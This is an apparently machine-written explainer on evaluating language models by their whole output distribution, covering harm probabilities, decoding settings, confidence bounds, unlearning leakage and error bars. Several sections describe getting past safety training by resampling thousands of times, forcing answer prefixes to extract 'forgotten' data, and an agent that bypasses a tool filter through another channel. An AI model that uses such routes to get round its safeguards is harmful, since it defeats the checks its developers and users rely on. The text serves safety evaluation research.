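# Evaluating a Language Model's Full Output Distribution Instead of Sampled Responses

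## What an output distribution is and what a sample shows of it

A large language model is a computer program that generates text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes the probability of every possible next piece, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two people who ask it the same question can therefore get different answers, and one answer may be harmful or mistaken while the other is fine.

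People who evaluate language models for safety or capability usually give a model a set of prompts, collect one or a few responses to each, and report the share that were harmful or correct. These figures describe *sampled responses*, which are random draws from the model's *output distribution*. The output distribution is the set of probabilities the model assigns to every possible response, given one prompt and one set of *decoding settings*, the rules that turn next-token probabilities into text. Researchers agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether a claim about a model should describe its sampled responses or its output distribution.

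### From tokens to whole responses

A language model generates text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of entries. Given the text so far, the model computes a score (a *logit*) for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes generation as a loop in which the program computes the next-token probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit.

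Each draw depends on the ones before it, so the probability of a complete response follows from the chain rule of probability. For a prompt x and a response y made of the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A model's possible responses to a prompt form a tree with the prompt at its root. Each branch is a possible next token with its probability, and each leaf is a complete response whose probability is the product of the probabilities along the branches that lead to it. The output distribution is the full list of leaves with their probabilities. For a real model, this list is too long to write out because the number of leaves grows exponentially with the length of the response.

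Any single long response is very improbable. If each of 100 tokens had a probability of 0.9, the whole response would have a probability of about 0.00003. Evaluators therefore care about the combined probability of a group of responses, such as all refusals or all correct answers, and rarely about the probability of one exact wording.

### Decoding settings

The simplest rule is *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable next token and so produces one response per prompt. All the other common rules adjust the next-token probabilities and then sample a token from them.

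*Temperature* is a number that the software divides the logits by before applying the softmax. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescaling. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1 have probabilities of about 0.84 and 0.16 at temperature 0.5, and about 0.60 and 0.40 at temperature 2. Sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature falls towards zero, but according to Real Python, a setting of zero does not make results fully deterministic in practice.

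*Top-k* sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales those that remain. With k = 1, it is the same as greedy decoding. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) explains that a fixed k includes gibberish when the model is nearly certain of the next word and excludes good words when many would do. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced *top-p* or *nucleus* sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the number of tokens kept varies from step to step.

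Top-k and top-p matter a good deal for rare behaviour because they give some tokens a probability of exactly zero. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, was designed to cut off the unreliable low-probability end of the next-token distribution. Any response that needs a token the rule has cut off also has zero probability, so a harmful response that begins with an unlikely word may be possible under one setting and impossible under another.

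An outside evaluator cannot always choose the temperature or top-p value. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* lists a temperature between 0 and 2 and a top-p value, but states that support differs by model. Moonshot AI fixes both for its kimi-k2.6 model, with top-p at 0.95. According to Real Python, Anthropic's API rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

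### The judge and the harm probability

To measure how often a model's responses are harmful or correct, an evaluator needs a *judge* (a person, program or model) to classify each response. Nazeri and colleagues allow the judge to be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator, and require only that it return 0 or 1 for any response.

The *harm probability* of a prompt is then the summed probability of all the responses that the judge marks harmful. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, define it this way for responses up to a fixed length:

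harm probability(x) = sum of P(y | x) over every response y with judge(x, y) = 1

The same sum, taken over correct responses instead of harmful ones, gives the probability that the model solves a problem, so the definition applies to capability as well as safety.

The measured probability of harm depends on the judge as well as the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a judge that scores each response at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and counted a response as harmful if it scored at least 0.75. A cut-off of 0.5 could have raised the harm probabilities but not lowered them, with no change in the model. Some judges are also random. For instance, a second language model used as a judge may label the same text differently each time. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues,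 2025) points out that the measured probability then describes the whole evaluation pipeline rather than the tested system alone.

### A small tree

Suppose a model receives a harmful request. The first token of its response begins a refusal with probability 0.7 and a compliant answer with probability 0.3. Every refusal stays harmless. A compliant answer is harmful with probability 0.5 and otherwise too vague to be useful.

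| Response | Probability | Judge's label |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.70 | harmless |
| Compliance, vague | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | harmless |
| Compliance, harmful | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | harmful |

The harm probability is 0.15. Greedy decoding never reveals it because the most probable first token is the refusal, so an evaluator who repeats the test a thousand times sees only refusals. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate their method with a similar tree, in which the greedy path ends in a safe refusal while the harmful branches have a probability of 0.28.

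Decoding settings also change the probability of a harmful response. Assume that the harmful and vague continuations diverge at a single token, where each is equally likely. At temperature 0.5 the probability of harm drops to about 0.08, and at temperature 2 it rises to about 0.20. With top-p at 0.7, the refusal token alone reaches the threshold, so the probability of harm is zero.

Random sampling does find the harmful branch, given enough draws. One draw misses it with probability 1 − p, where p is the harm probability, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one harmful response in n draws is therefore

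1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 0.15 and ten draws this is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%. One evaluator in five who took ten samples would still see nothing wrong. For rarer events the chance falls off quickly:

| Harm probability | 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 15% | 80% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

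The same formula applies to a product with many users. Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response. The expected number of harmful responses is one a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%, because some days have none and others have two or three.

Real models behave much like the small tree. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained, open-weight models, without using any trick to bypass their safeguards. For each request, they took one greedy response and then 10,000 samples at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, and at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them over 10,000 samples. The share rose from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

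These figures can include the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, then by the formula above it would flag at least one of 10,000 responses for 63% of prompts, even if the model never gave a harmful response. Part of such a rise can therefore come from the judge, and a count of prompts with at least one flagged response does not separate the judge's errors from harmful responses.

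### From a count to a range

Evaluators do not know p, so they use a count, say x harmful responses in n draws, to work out which values of p are compatible with it. A *confidence interval* is a range computed from the samples. If the whole experiment were repeated many times, the ranges computed this way would contain p in a stated share of the repetitions, such as 95%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval (1934) is the standard cautious choice for a simple rate. It uses exact binomial probabilities rather than a bell-curve approximation. If a sample contains x harmful responses, the upper end of the 95% interval is the rate at which x or fewer would occur with a probability of 2.5%, and the lower end is the rate at which x or more would occur with that probability. An evaluator who samples the small tree ten times and sees one harmful response gets an interval from about 0.3% to 45%. With 15 harmful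 responses in 100 samples, the interval narrows to roughly 9% to 24%.

A count of zero harmful responses is the important case for safety work, and evaluators easily misread it. If the true rate of harmful responses is p, the probability of seeing none in 100 draws is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03. A count of zero in 100 draws is therefore still compatible with a harm rate of up to about 3%, using a one-sided 95% bound. This bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of draws. Nazeri and colleagues keep the two-sided convention even when the count is zero, which raises the upper limit to about 3.6%. The lower limit is zero under both conventions, because a model that never produces harmful responses would give the same result.

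All of this assumes that the draws are independent and that p stays the same. It applies only to the prompt and settings the evaluator used.

### Four kinds of claim

"The model refused" is a claim about one response, and it can be checked by reading the transcript. A single harmful response, if judged correctly, proves that harmful responses have a probability above zero in the output distribution, but a single refusal is consistent with almost any probability of harm.

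An average rate, such as "the model answers 2% of these requests harmfully", describes many draws, often over many prompts. A modest sample estimates it well, but the average doesn't show how the harm is spread across prompts. A benchmark of 100 prompts that each have a harm probability of 0.005 has the same average as one where 99 prompts have a probability of 0 and the last has 0.5. A user who sends that last prompt is 100 times as likely to get a harmful response as a user who sends any prompt from the first benchmark.

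Claims about the *tail* concern the responses, or the prompts, on which a behaviour is rare or at its most extreme. Examples include the claim that a given prompt yields a harmful response less than once in 10,000 draws, or a claim about the worst prompt in a set. Kher and colleagues compute two such quantities separately from the mean. One is the lowest refusal probability among a benchmark's harmful prompts, and the other is the number of prompts on which a system behaves as desired with a probability above some threshold, such as 95%. As the table of draws above indicates, tail claims take many samples to check, because a hundred samples will usually include no instance of an event with a probability of 0.0001.

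A proven bound has no sampling error. Nazeri and colleagues search part of the tree and add up the exact probabilities of the harmful responses they find. The sum is a lower bound on the true harm probability. If the harmful 0.15 in the small tree consisted of three responses with a probability of 0.05 each, finding two of them would prove a harm probability of at least 0.10. In one test on a weapons-related request to Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1, ordinary sampling produced no harmful responses and gave a 95% interval from zero to 5.2%. With the same limit of 1,000 generated tokens, the tree search proved a lower bound of about 0.0000004.

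That proves the judge's label can occur, but proving safety would require an upper bound. The upper bounds in this work come from Clopper-Pearson and hold only at a stated confidence. The proof also takes the judge's labels as given. Here the judge was a list of three forbidden terms, which would flag even a refusal that mentioned one of them.

### What the distribution depends on

A harm probability is meaningful only if the evaluator says what was held fixed. For this reason, Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, extend the tree to include the choice of prompt before the response and the judge's interpretation after it. Someone who wants to know the capital of Scotland may type a full question or just two words, and each wording has its own output distribution. The judge's interpretation can vary as well. Herbold and Lemmerich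 ask analysts to state which of these parts they fix and which they vary. They also treat a change of temperature as in effect a change of model.

The software around a model also affects which responses users see. If a filter catches nine in ten of the harmful responses in the small tree, the model's probability of producing a harmful response is still 0.15, but the probability that a user sees one is 0.015. Kher and colleagues therefore define their probabilities for the whole system, which may include web search or other tools, and do not require the evaluator to know its parts.

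Commercial systems can be more complicated than a single filter. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* describes safety classifiers that run alongside Claude Fable 5.1 and can decline a request. Customers can have declined requests sent automatically to another model, either Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. An evaluator who tests the service with that option enabled samples from a mixture of models, and the classifiers determine how often each one answers.

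## The case for making claims about the whole distribution

Most deployed language models draw their responses at random, but evaluators have often tested them with greedy decoding. Researchers who want safety claims to describe the whole output distribution argue that a model can pass a test of one or a few responses and still fail in ordinary use. They add that for some failures, such as revealing a password, even a small probability is too high.

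### Forgetting that holds only for the likeliest answer

The argument developed in research on *machine unlearning*, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer outputs particular information, such as a private person's details or a copyrighted text, but stays useful for everything else. Retraining the model without that data would cost too much, so developers train the finished model further instead.

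In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2025) asked whether models that seem to have forgotten information under greedy decoding still leak it when an evaluator samples from them. They first posted the paper in October 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the next year.

One of their tests used a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They asked it questions about the books and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. With greedy decoding, the model appeared to have forgotten the books. They then sampled 1,024 answers per question and computed an upper bound on the probability of a leak. For 38% of the questions, the bound was above 10%. At this sample size and their 99% confidence level, that requires about 80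 leaking answers, so the model leaked on these questions in roughly 8% of samples or more. It may also have leaked on the other questions, but less often.

Their second test used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. They trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on all the authors and then used several unlearning methods to try to make it forget a tenth of them. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the true one. On average, sampled answers leaked no more than the greedy answer. For negative preference optimization (NPO), the strongest existing method, the greedy score was 0.22 and the sampled average was 0.21. Sampling also let them measure how much the scores varied, with a standard deviation of 0.06 for NPO and 0.10 for the weakest method.

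The TOFU averages reported by Scholten and colleagues support the claim that two models with the same greedy score can differ in how often they give a much more revealing answer. They do not support the paper's broader claim that sampling retrieves "most if not all" of the forgotten information.

Their remedy reduces the spread by adding a penalty during unlearning that makes the model put nearly all its probability on a single token at each step when answering the questions it should forget. It also sets the temperature to zero whenever the model is confident enough. On TOFU, this reduced the standard deviation to 0.00 but lowered the average only from 0.21 to 0.20.

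They also sampled 1,024 responses to each of 100 harmful requests from a benchmark called JailbreakBench. For all three models they tested, greedy decoding understated how often the responses were toxic.

### Bounds that hold for any distribution

Nobody can list a real model's full output distribution, so Scholten and colleagues use samples to derive upper bounds on leakage. The bounds hold with a chosen probability, 1 − α, for any output distribution.

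The first bound is the one-sided form of the Clopper-Pearson interval, for a judge that labels each answer as a leak or not. If S of n sampled answers leak, the upper bound u solves the following equation, in which Binomial(n, u) is the number of leaks in n answers that each leak with probability u:

P(Binomial(n, u) ≤ S) = α

The bound fails only if the true leak probability is higher than u. This happens only when the count is so low that, at the true probability, the chance of getting that count or a lower one is below α. The total probability of such counts is at most α, so the bound holds with probability at least 1 − α. If no sampled answer leaks, the equation becomes (1 − u)^n = α. With 1,024 samples and α = 0.01, u is then about 0.45%.

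The second bound is for partial leaks, where each answer gets a score X between 0 and 1. Let F(x) be the true probability of a score of x or lower, and let Fₙ(x) be the share of the n sampled answers with such a score. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality (1956) limits how far the sampled curve can rise above the true one:

P(Fₙ(x) − F(x) > ε for some x) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to α gives ε = √(ln(1/α) / 2n). With probability at least 1 − α, F(x) is therefore no lower than Fₙ(x) − ε at any x. The probability of a score above x is 1 − F(x), so

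P(X > x) ≤ 1 − Fₙ(x) + ε, for every x

With the same settings, ε is about 0.047. If none of the 1,024 answers scores above x, the evaluator can conclude only that at most 4.7% of all answers would, which is ten times the limit from the first bound. The second bound is looser because it covers every threshold at once. An evaluator who chooses a single threshold in advance can count the answers above it and use the first bound instead. Reducing ε to 0.001 would take about 2.3 million samples.

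Each bound applies to one prompt under one set of decoding settings. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't assess a model's output distribution for every possible input.

### Later tests of unlearning

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how leakage grows as a user asks again. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. If the judge gives only 0 or 1, it equals the probability that at least one of the k answers leaks. They sampled 200 answers per question and, where c of them leaked, computed the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain a leak:

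leak@k = 1 − C(200 − c, k) / C(200, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Using all 200 answers gives a steadier estimate than drawing k answers once and keeping the worst.

They also changed the judge. ROUGE-L can give a high score to an answer that repeats the wording of the true sentence but gets the secret wrong, so on TOFU they used a program that checks whether the answer implies the true one. These are some of their TOFU results for a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, at temperature 1 and with no top-p cut-off:

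| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the data | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| NPO with Scholten and colleagues' penalty | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.764 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 |
| Partial model collapse | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.149 |
| RULE (their own method) | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

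The penalty that had removed the spread in the earlier work gave no protection here. The ranking of the methods can also depend on the number of answers. LoUK leaks less than half as much as BLUR-NPO in a single answer but more in 128. But Reisizadeh and colleagues report that the methods kept their ranking under greedy decoding in almost all their tests. An evaluator may therefore learn little from sampling about which method is best, but can learn a lot about whether a model leaks.

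The retrained model was never trained on the invented authors, yet it reached a score of 0.622 with 128 answers. A model that guesses an author's field of work 128 times will often be right at least once. Much of the rise in the other rows could also come from guessing, so the evidence of retained information is the gap between an unlearned model's score and the retrained model's. For NPO that gap is 0.123 at 128 answers, and BLUR-NPO scores below the retrained model.

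Reisizadeh and colleagues also explain how a model can pass a greedy test and still leak a secret. Unlearning may lower the probability of the secret's first token but leave the probabilities of the tokens that follow it intact. If sampling produces that first token, the model then generates the rest with high confidence. Measured leakage therefore also depends on the decoding settings. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly grew with the number of sampled answers, even at temperature 1. A company that fixes top-p at a low value could truthfully report little leakage, but the report would not cover people who download the model and choose their own settings.

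Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, argue that a model that leaks under sampling cannot match one that never saw the data, whatever its benchmark scores. They introduced partial model collapse, which repeatedly trains a model on its own answers, favouring those that differ most from its earlier answers. When they scored the worst of 100 sampled answers to each question, their method leaked little, as did a simpler one that trains the model to answer that it doesn't know. But the simpler method leaked heavily when they forced each answer to begin with a fixed phrase. A model can therefore pass a sampling test and still contain the information. They also concede that a model may infer private facts it was never trained on, and that a bound for fixed prompts does not establish unlearning in a broader sense.

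Some researchers prefer greedy decoding. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes it as stricter than sampling and better at exposing failures. That is true when the leak is the most likely answer. If the secret is a single word with a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding always reveals it, while a single sample misses it 40% of the time. But if another word is more likely, greedy decoding never reveals the secret, as it missed the harmful branch of the small tree.

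Changing the prompt can also recover more "forgotten" knowledge than sampling does. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, under greedy decoding, prompts altered to emphasise certain key words recovered about twice as much as Scholten and colleagues' sampling test.

### Ten thousand answers to each request

In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Angell and colleagues applied the argument to harmful requests in the 10,000-sample experiment described earlier. The table gives the results for all five of their models, as percentages of the 313 requests that drew at least one harmful response.

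| Model | Greedy, 1 response | 10,000 samples | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 6 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 46 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 40 times |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 27 times |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 60 times |

The last four rows of the greedy column represent only five, five, three and one requests, so the 60-fold increase for Olmo-3-7B starts from a single harmful response. The right-hand column separates the models much better. Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B differ by two requests under greedy decoding but by 47 percentage points after 10,000 samples.

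Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie under greedy decoding. With a modest number of samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests, but after 1,000 samples per request the order reversed. This can happen in a hypothetical case where model A has a harm probability of 0.1 on 5% of requests, model B has a harm probability of 0.001 on 60%, and both have zero on the rest. Someone who makes each request once is more likely to get a harmful response from A, which fails on 0.5% of requests compared with 0.06% for B. Someone who repeats each request 10,000 times gets at least one harmful response on 60% of requests from B, compared with 5% from A.

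A share such as 74.0% counts a request that draws one harmful response in 10,000 the same as one that draws thousands, so it is not a harm probability. For people who want claims about the distribution, this is a reason to report each request's harm probability, which Angell and colleagues go on to estimate with fewer samples.

A smaller experiment by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, indicates how much the judge can add to such a rise. They sent 50 harmful requests to a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. With one response per request, none of their three judges found a success. They then sampled 100 responses per request at temperature 0.8. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases found a success for every request, a trained classifier for 80% of them, and a language model with a detailed rubric for 50%. One researcher's informal reading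 put the share at about 42%. Some of the responses judged successful were incoherent text containing words from the request.

Judging errors that add up over 100 responses explain part of the gap between the judges. But even the lowest estimate is 42%, compared with zero from a single response, so judge error probably does not account for the whole rise. The evidence is weak because it comes from one small model and an informal reading. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the extra successes reveal suppressed behaviour or are a by-product of sampling.

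### The argument from scale

A rare failure matters more when a model answers many queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applies an approach from reliability engineering, in which engineers stress a product to learn how often it fails. Broadwater treats each response as a trial, estimates the probability of failure from repeated samples, and uses it to project the number of failures in deployment. Models that scored similarly on a shallow test of three responses per prompt at temperature zero had substantially different failure rates under repeated sampling.

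In the earlier example of a million queries a day, the expected number of harmful responses was one, but the chance of at least one was only about 63%. A footnote in the paper by Angell and colleagues treats the two as equal. They are nearly equal only when n × p, the number of queries times the chance of harm in each, is far below 1. When n × p is 0.01, for instance, the chance of at least one harmful response is 0.995%. The error has little effect on the argument, because with a billion such queries the expected number is 1,000 and at least one harmful response is practically certain.

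The expected number of failures is correct even if failures come in clusters, but the 63% figure is correct only if queries are independent. Broadwater notes that responses from a deployed system may be correlated, for example through temporary faults in the software that serves the model. If failures usually came ten at a time, the average could still be one a day, but most days would have none.

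A larger problem is the choice of n. A harm probability belongs to a prompt, so it can be multiplied only by the number of times users send that prompt, or prompts like it. The expected number of harmful responses is

sum over prompts x of (number of times users send x) × (harm probability of x)

Angell and colleagues point out that people query language models billions of times a day, but most of those queries are nothing like their 313 requests. Suppose that out of a billion queries a day, one in a million is a harmful request with a 0.0001 probability of getting a harmful response. There would then be 1,000 such requests a day and one harmful response every ten days. If the share of harmful requests were a hundred times higher, there would be ten harmful responses a day. Small probabilities can therefore matter at scale, but working out how much they matter for a particular product requires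 data on what its users ask.

### What a probability leaves out

A harm probability also counts every flagged response equally. A million mildly rude replies and a million sets of working weapons instructions would give the same figure if the judge flagged both. Rare, mild failures may not justify much effort, even if heavy use produces many of them.

The judge in the experiment by Angell and colleagues grades responses by how useful they would be to a malicious user. But a grade of four out of five is enough to count as harmful, and the rubric describes grades two to four as partial help that may be incomplete, vague or wrong. One of the harmful responses they print as examples opens with a legal warning and then offers general steps. For some of the requests in the 74.0%, even the worst response may therefore have been of limited use to anyone.

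Supporters of distributional claims can answer that the fault lies in using yes-or-no judges, and that their framework can account for severity. If the judge assigns each response a severity s(y) between 0 and 1, the expected severity for a prompt is the sum of P(y | x) × s(y) over all responses. The second bound above then limits the probability of a response more severe than a chosen level.

Evaluators rarely define severity, or even harm, precisely enough. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) surveyed 76 papers on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. In 23 of them, the researchers did not define what counts as harmful, and in 18 they left that to the model acting as judge.

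A yes-or-no judge can also miss a serious failure. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) describes tests of AI agents that use software tools. A filter on those tools reduced the attack success rate to zero, but one episode (2% of the total) still reached level 4 on a graded severity scale because the agent found another channel for the action. Of the models tested without a defense, the worst reached level 6 in only 2% of its episodes.

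A further objection, about misuse, is that someone who needs 10,000 attempts to get one harmful answer may gain nothing from it. A person typing by hand would give up long before then, and anyone who persisted would have to recognise the one correct answer among the vague and mistaken ones. The rare answer also changes nothing if a search engine or a less careful model supplies the same information at once. Repeated sampling cannot show whether the answer adds anything, because it does not compare the answer with what the person could find elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues state that judges' scores do not measure a response's capacity to cause harm, and they recommend reporting severity and the cost of an attack separately from the success rate.

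### Private data and automated queries

The objection is weaker for private data. Scholten and colleagues give the examples of social security numbers, passwords and copyrighted text, where a leak in a small fraction of samples can be as bad as a leak in most of them. The model may be the only public source of the information, and disclosing it does harm even if the user never asked for it and has no use for it.

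How much an attacker learns depends on whether they can check the answer. They can test a password by trying to log in, so one correct answer among 10,000 is enough. A home address is harder to confirm, so the true one may be lost among thousands of invented ones. Similarly, a correct guess from the retrained model in the *Leak@k* tests discloses little if nobody can tell it from the wrong guesses.

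Automation also weakens the objection. A program can send the same request thousands of times and discard the refusals. If each response has probability p of being harmful, the first harmful one takes 1/p attempts on average, or 10,000 when p is 0.0001. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) identifies this as a practical vulnerability. Its tests found 454 combinations of prompt and model with at least one compliant response, and judging prompts by a single response misclassified 7.6% of them. A provider can slow an attacker down by limiting repeated requests, but not when the attacker runs the model on their own computer. Anyone can download the five models that Angell and colleagues tested.

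The attacker still needs to pick out the useful response, and an automatic judge that makes mistakes will also mislead the attacker. This obstacle mostly disappears when a program can test the result, as with a request for working attack code.

Repeated queries can come from AI agents as well as attackers. Broadwater mentions these agents, which may retry a step when it fails. If an agent treats a refusal as a failure and retries until it gets a usable answer, it will, given enough attempts, reach the responses that safety training made rare.

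## The case for sampled responses with sound statistics

Researchers who defend sampled responses point out that the experiments that exposed leaks and rare harmful answers used sampling. They argue that evaluators learn about an output distribution by drawing responses from it, and that the usual fault in published evaluations is reporting a score without a margin of error.

Miller, then at the AI company Anthropic, set out this position in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). He observed that developers usually print the highest benchmark score in bold without testing whether the lead could be due to chance. Safety claims have the same problem. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests. Those scores help Anthropic decide whether to release a model and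 with which safeguards, so an error of a few points can matter.

### One response per question

Let pᵢ be the probability that a model answers question i correctly. A single sampled response scores 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is pᵢ. The average score over all the questions is therefore an *unbiased* estimate of the average pᵢ, meaning that it would be right on average if the evaluator repeated the test many times. One response gives little information about pᵢ for any single question, but over many questions the errors tend to cancel out.

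Greedy decoding, unlike sampling, can give a biased estimate of a model's average probability of answering correctly. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which that probability is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. The average is 2/3, but greedy decoding gets a question right whenever the probability is above 1/2, which is true of 3/4 of the questions, so the score is 75% instead of 67%. Adding questions does not correct the error. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make scores steadier, unless evaluators want to study the model at the lower temperature.

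The guarantee for single responses applies only to averages. Kher and colleagues point out that one response per prompt cannot distinguish a 0.6 chance of success from a 0.99 chance, since the model will probably succeed in both cases. To count the prompts on which a model is reliable, an evaluator has to sample several responses to each prompt.

### More questions or more responses

Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a larger population of similar questions. A score can then be inaccurate because of which questions happened to be included or which responses the model happened to give.

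Suppose there are n questions, and the evaluator draws K responses to each and averages them. For a given question, this average has expected value pᵢ and variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K. By the law of total variance, the variance across randomly chosen questions is the variance of the expected values plus the average of the variances:

Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / K

The benchmark score is the mean of n such averages, so its variance is

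(Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / K) / n

The square root of this is the *standard error*, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score.

For example, suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of success on half the questions and a 0.1 chance on the other half. Each probability is 0.4 from the mean of 0.5, so Var(pᵢ) is 0.16. The product pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.09 for every question.

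| Questions | Responses to each | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 2.9 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.1 points |

For the same total of 2,000 responses, asking new questions reduces the standard error far more than repeating old ones. Even unlimited responses to the 200 questions would leave a standard error of 2.8 points. If greedy decoding turned every success probability of 0.9 into a certain success and every 0.1 into a certain failure, Var(pᵢ) would rise to 0.25 and the standard error would again be 3.5 points. Drawing more responses to the same questions would not reduce it.

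The standard error is smaller if the evaluator cares only about these 200 questions. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes the two aims in a 2026 publication on benchmark statistics. In ExecutiveGov's summary, *benchmark accuracy* is performance on a fixed set of questions and *generalized accuracy* is performance across a broader population of similar ones. For benchmark accuracy, the choice of questions adds no error, so Var(pᵢ) drops out of the formula. The standard error in the example is then 2.1 points with one response per question and 0.7 with ten. Repeated sampling therefore makes an estimate of performance on a particular test much more precise, but does little for an estimate of a general skill.

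The formula also assumes the questions are independent. Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage of text or the same question in ten languages. A model that misinterprets the passage may get the whole group wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller corrects for this by adding the covariance between scores in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. A safety benchmark with many rewordings of each harmful request needs the same correction.

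Such calculations miss some errors. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing resources available during a test can change a coding agent's score by more than the few points that often separate the top models on a leaderboard. Two laboratories could publish narrow, correctly computed intervals and still disagree because their machines differed.

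### Comparing two models

Evaluators usually want to know which of two models is better. When both have answered the same questions, Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and computing the standard error of those differences. Question difficulty then partly cancels out, because models tend to do poorly on the same questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' question scores on popular benchmarks.

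The gain can be large. Suppose a second model answers the same 200 questions as the model in the example and does 2 points worse on each.

| Responses to each question | Standard error, models analysed separately | Standard error, paired differences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 10 | 4.1 points | 0.9 points |

Only the paired analysis with ten responses has a standard error small enough to distinguish a 2-point gap from chance. In this example, question difficulty is perfectly correlated between the models, which is the best case for pairing. Miller works through a more typical case with a correlation of 0.5 and 198 questions. The smallest true difference that a test would detect 80% of the time is 13.2 points with one response per question and 7.5 points with ten. Even if a model's answers had no randomness, detecting a 3-point difference would take about 969 questions.

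These figures weaken the general advice to prefer more questions. In a comparison of two models, question difficulty matters less and response randomness matters more, so repeated sampling is worthwhile.

### How often one response agrees with many

In the October 2026 version of *The Instability of Safety*, Erik Larsen tested how well a single refusal or compliance represents a model's usual behaviour. He sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. He drew 20 responses to each request from each model, using five random seeds (numbers that fix the random draws) at each of four temperatures. A language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests had responses with different labels.

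For Llama 3.1 8B, he also calculated how often the majority label from a few responses matched the majority label from all of them.

| Temperature | 1 response | 3 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |
| All four pooled | 92.5% | 95.1% |

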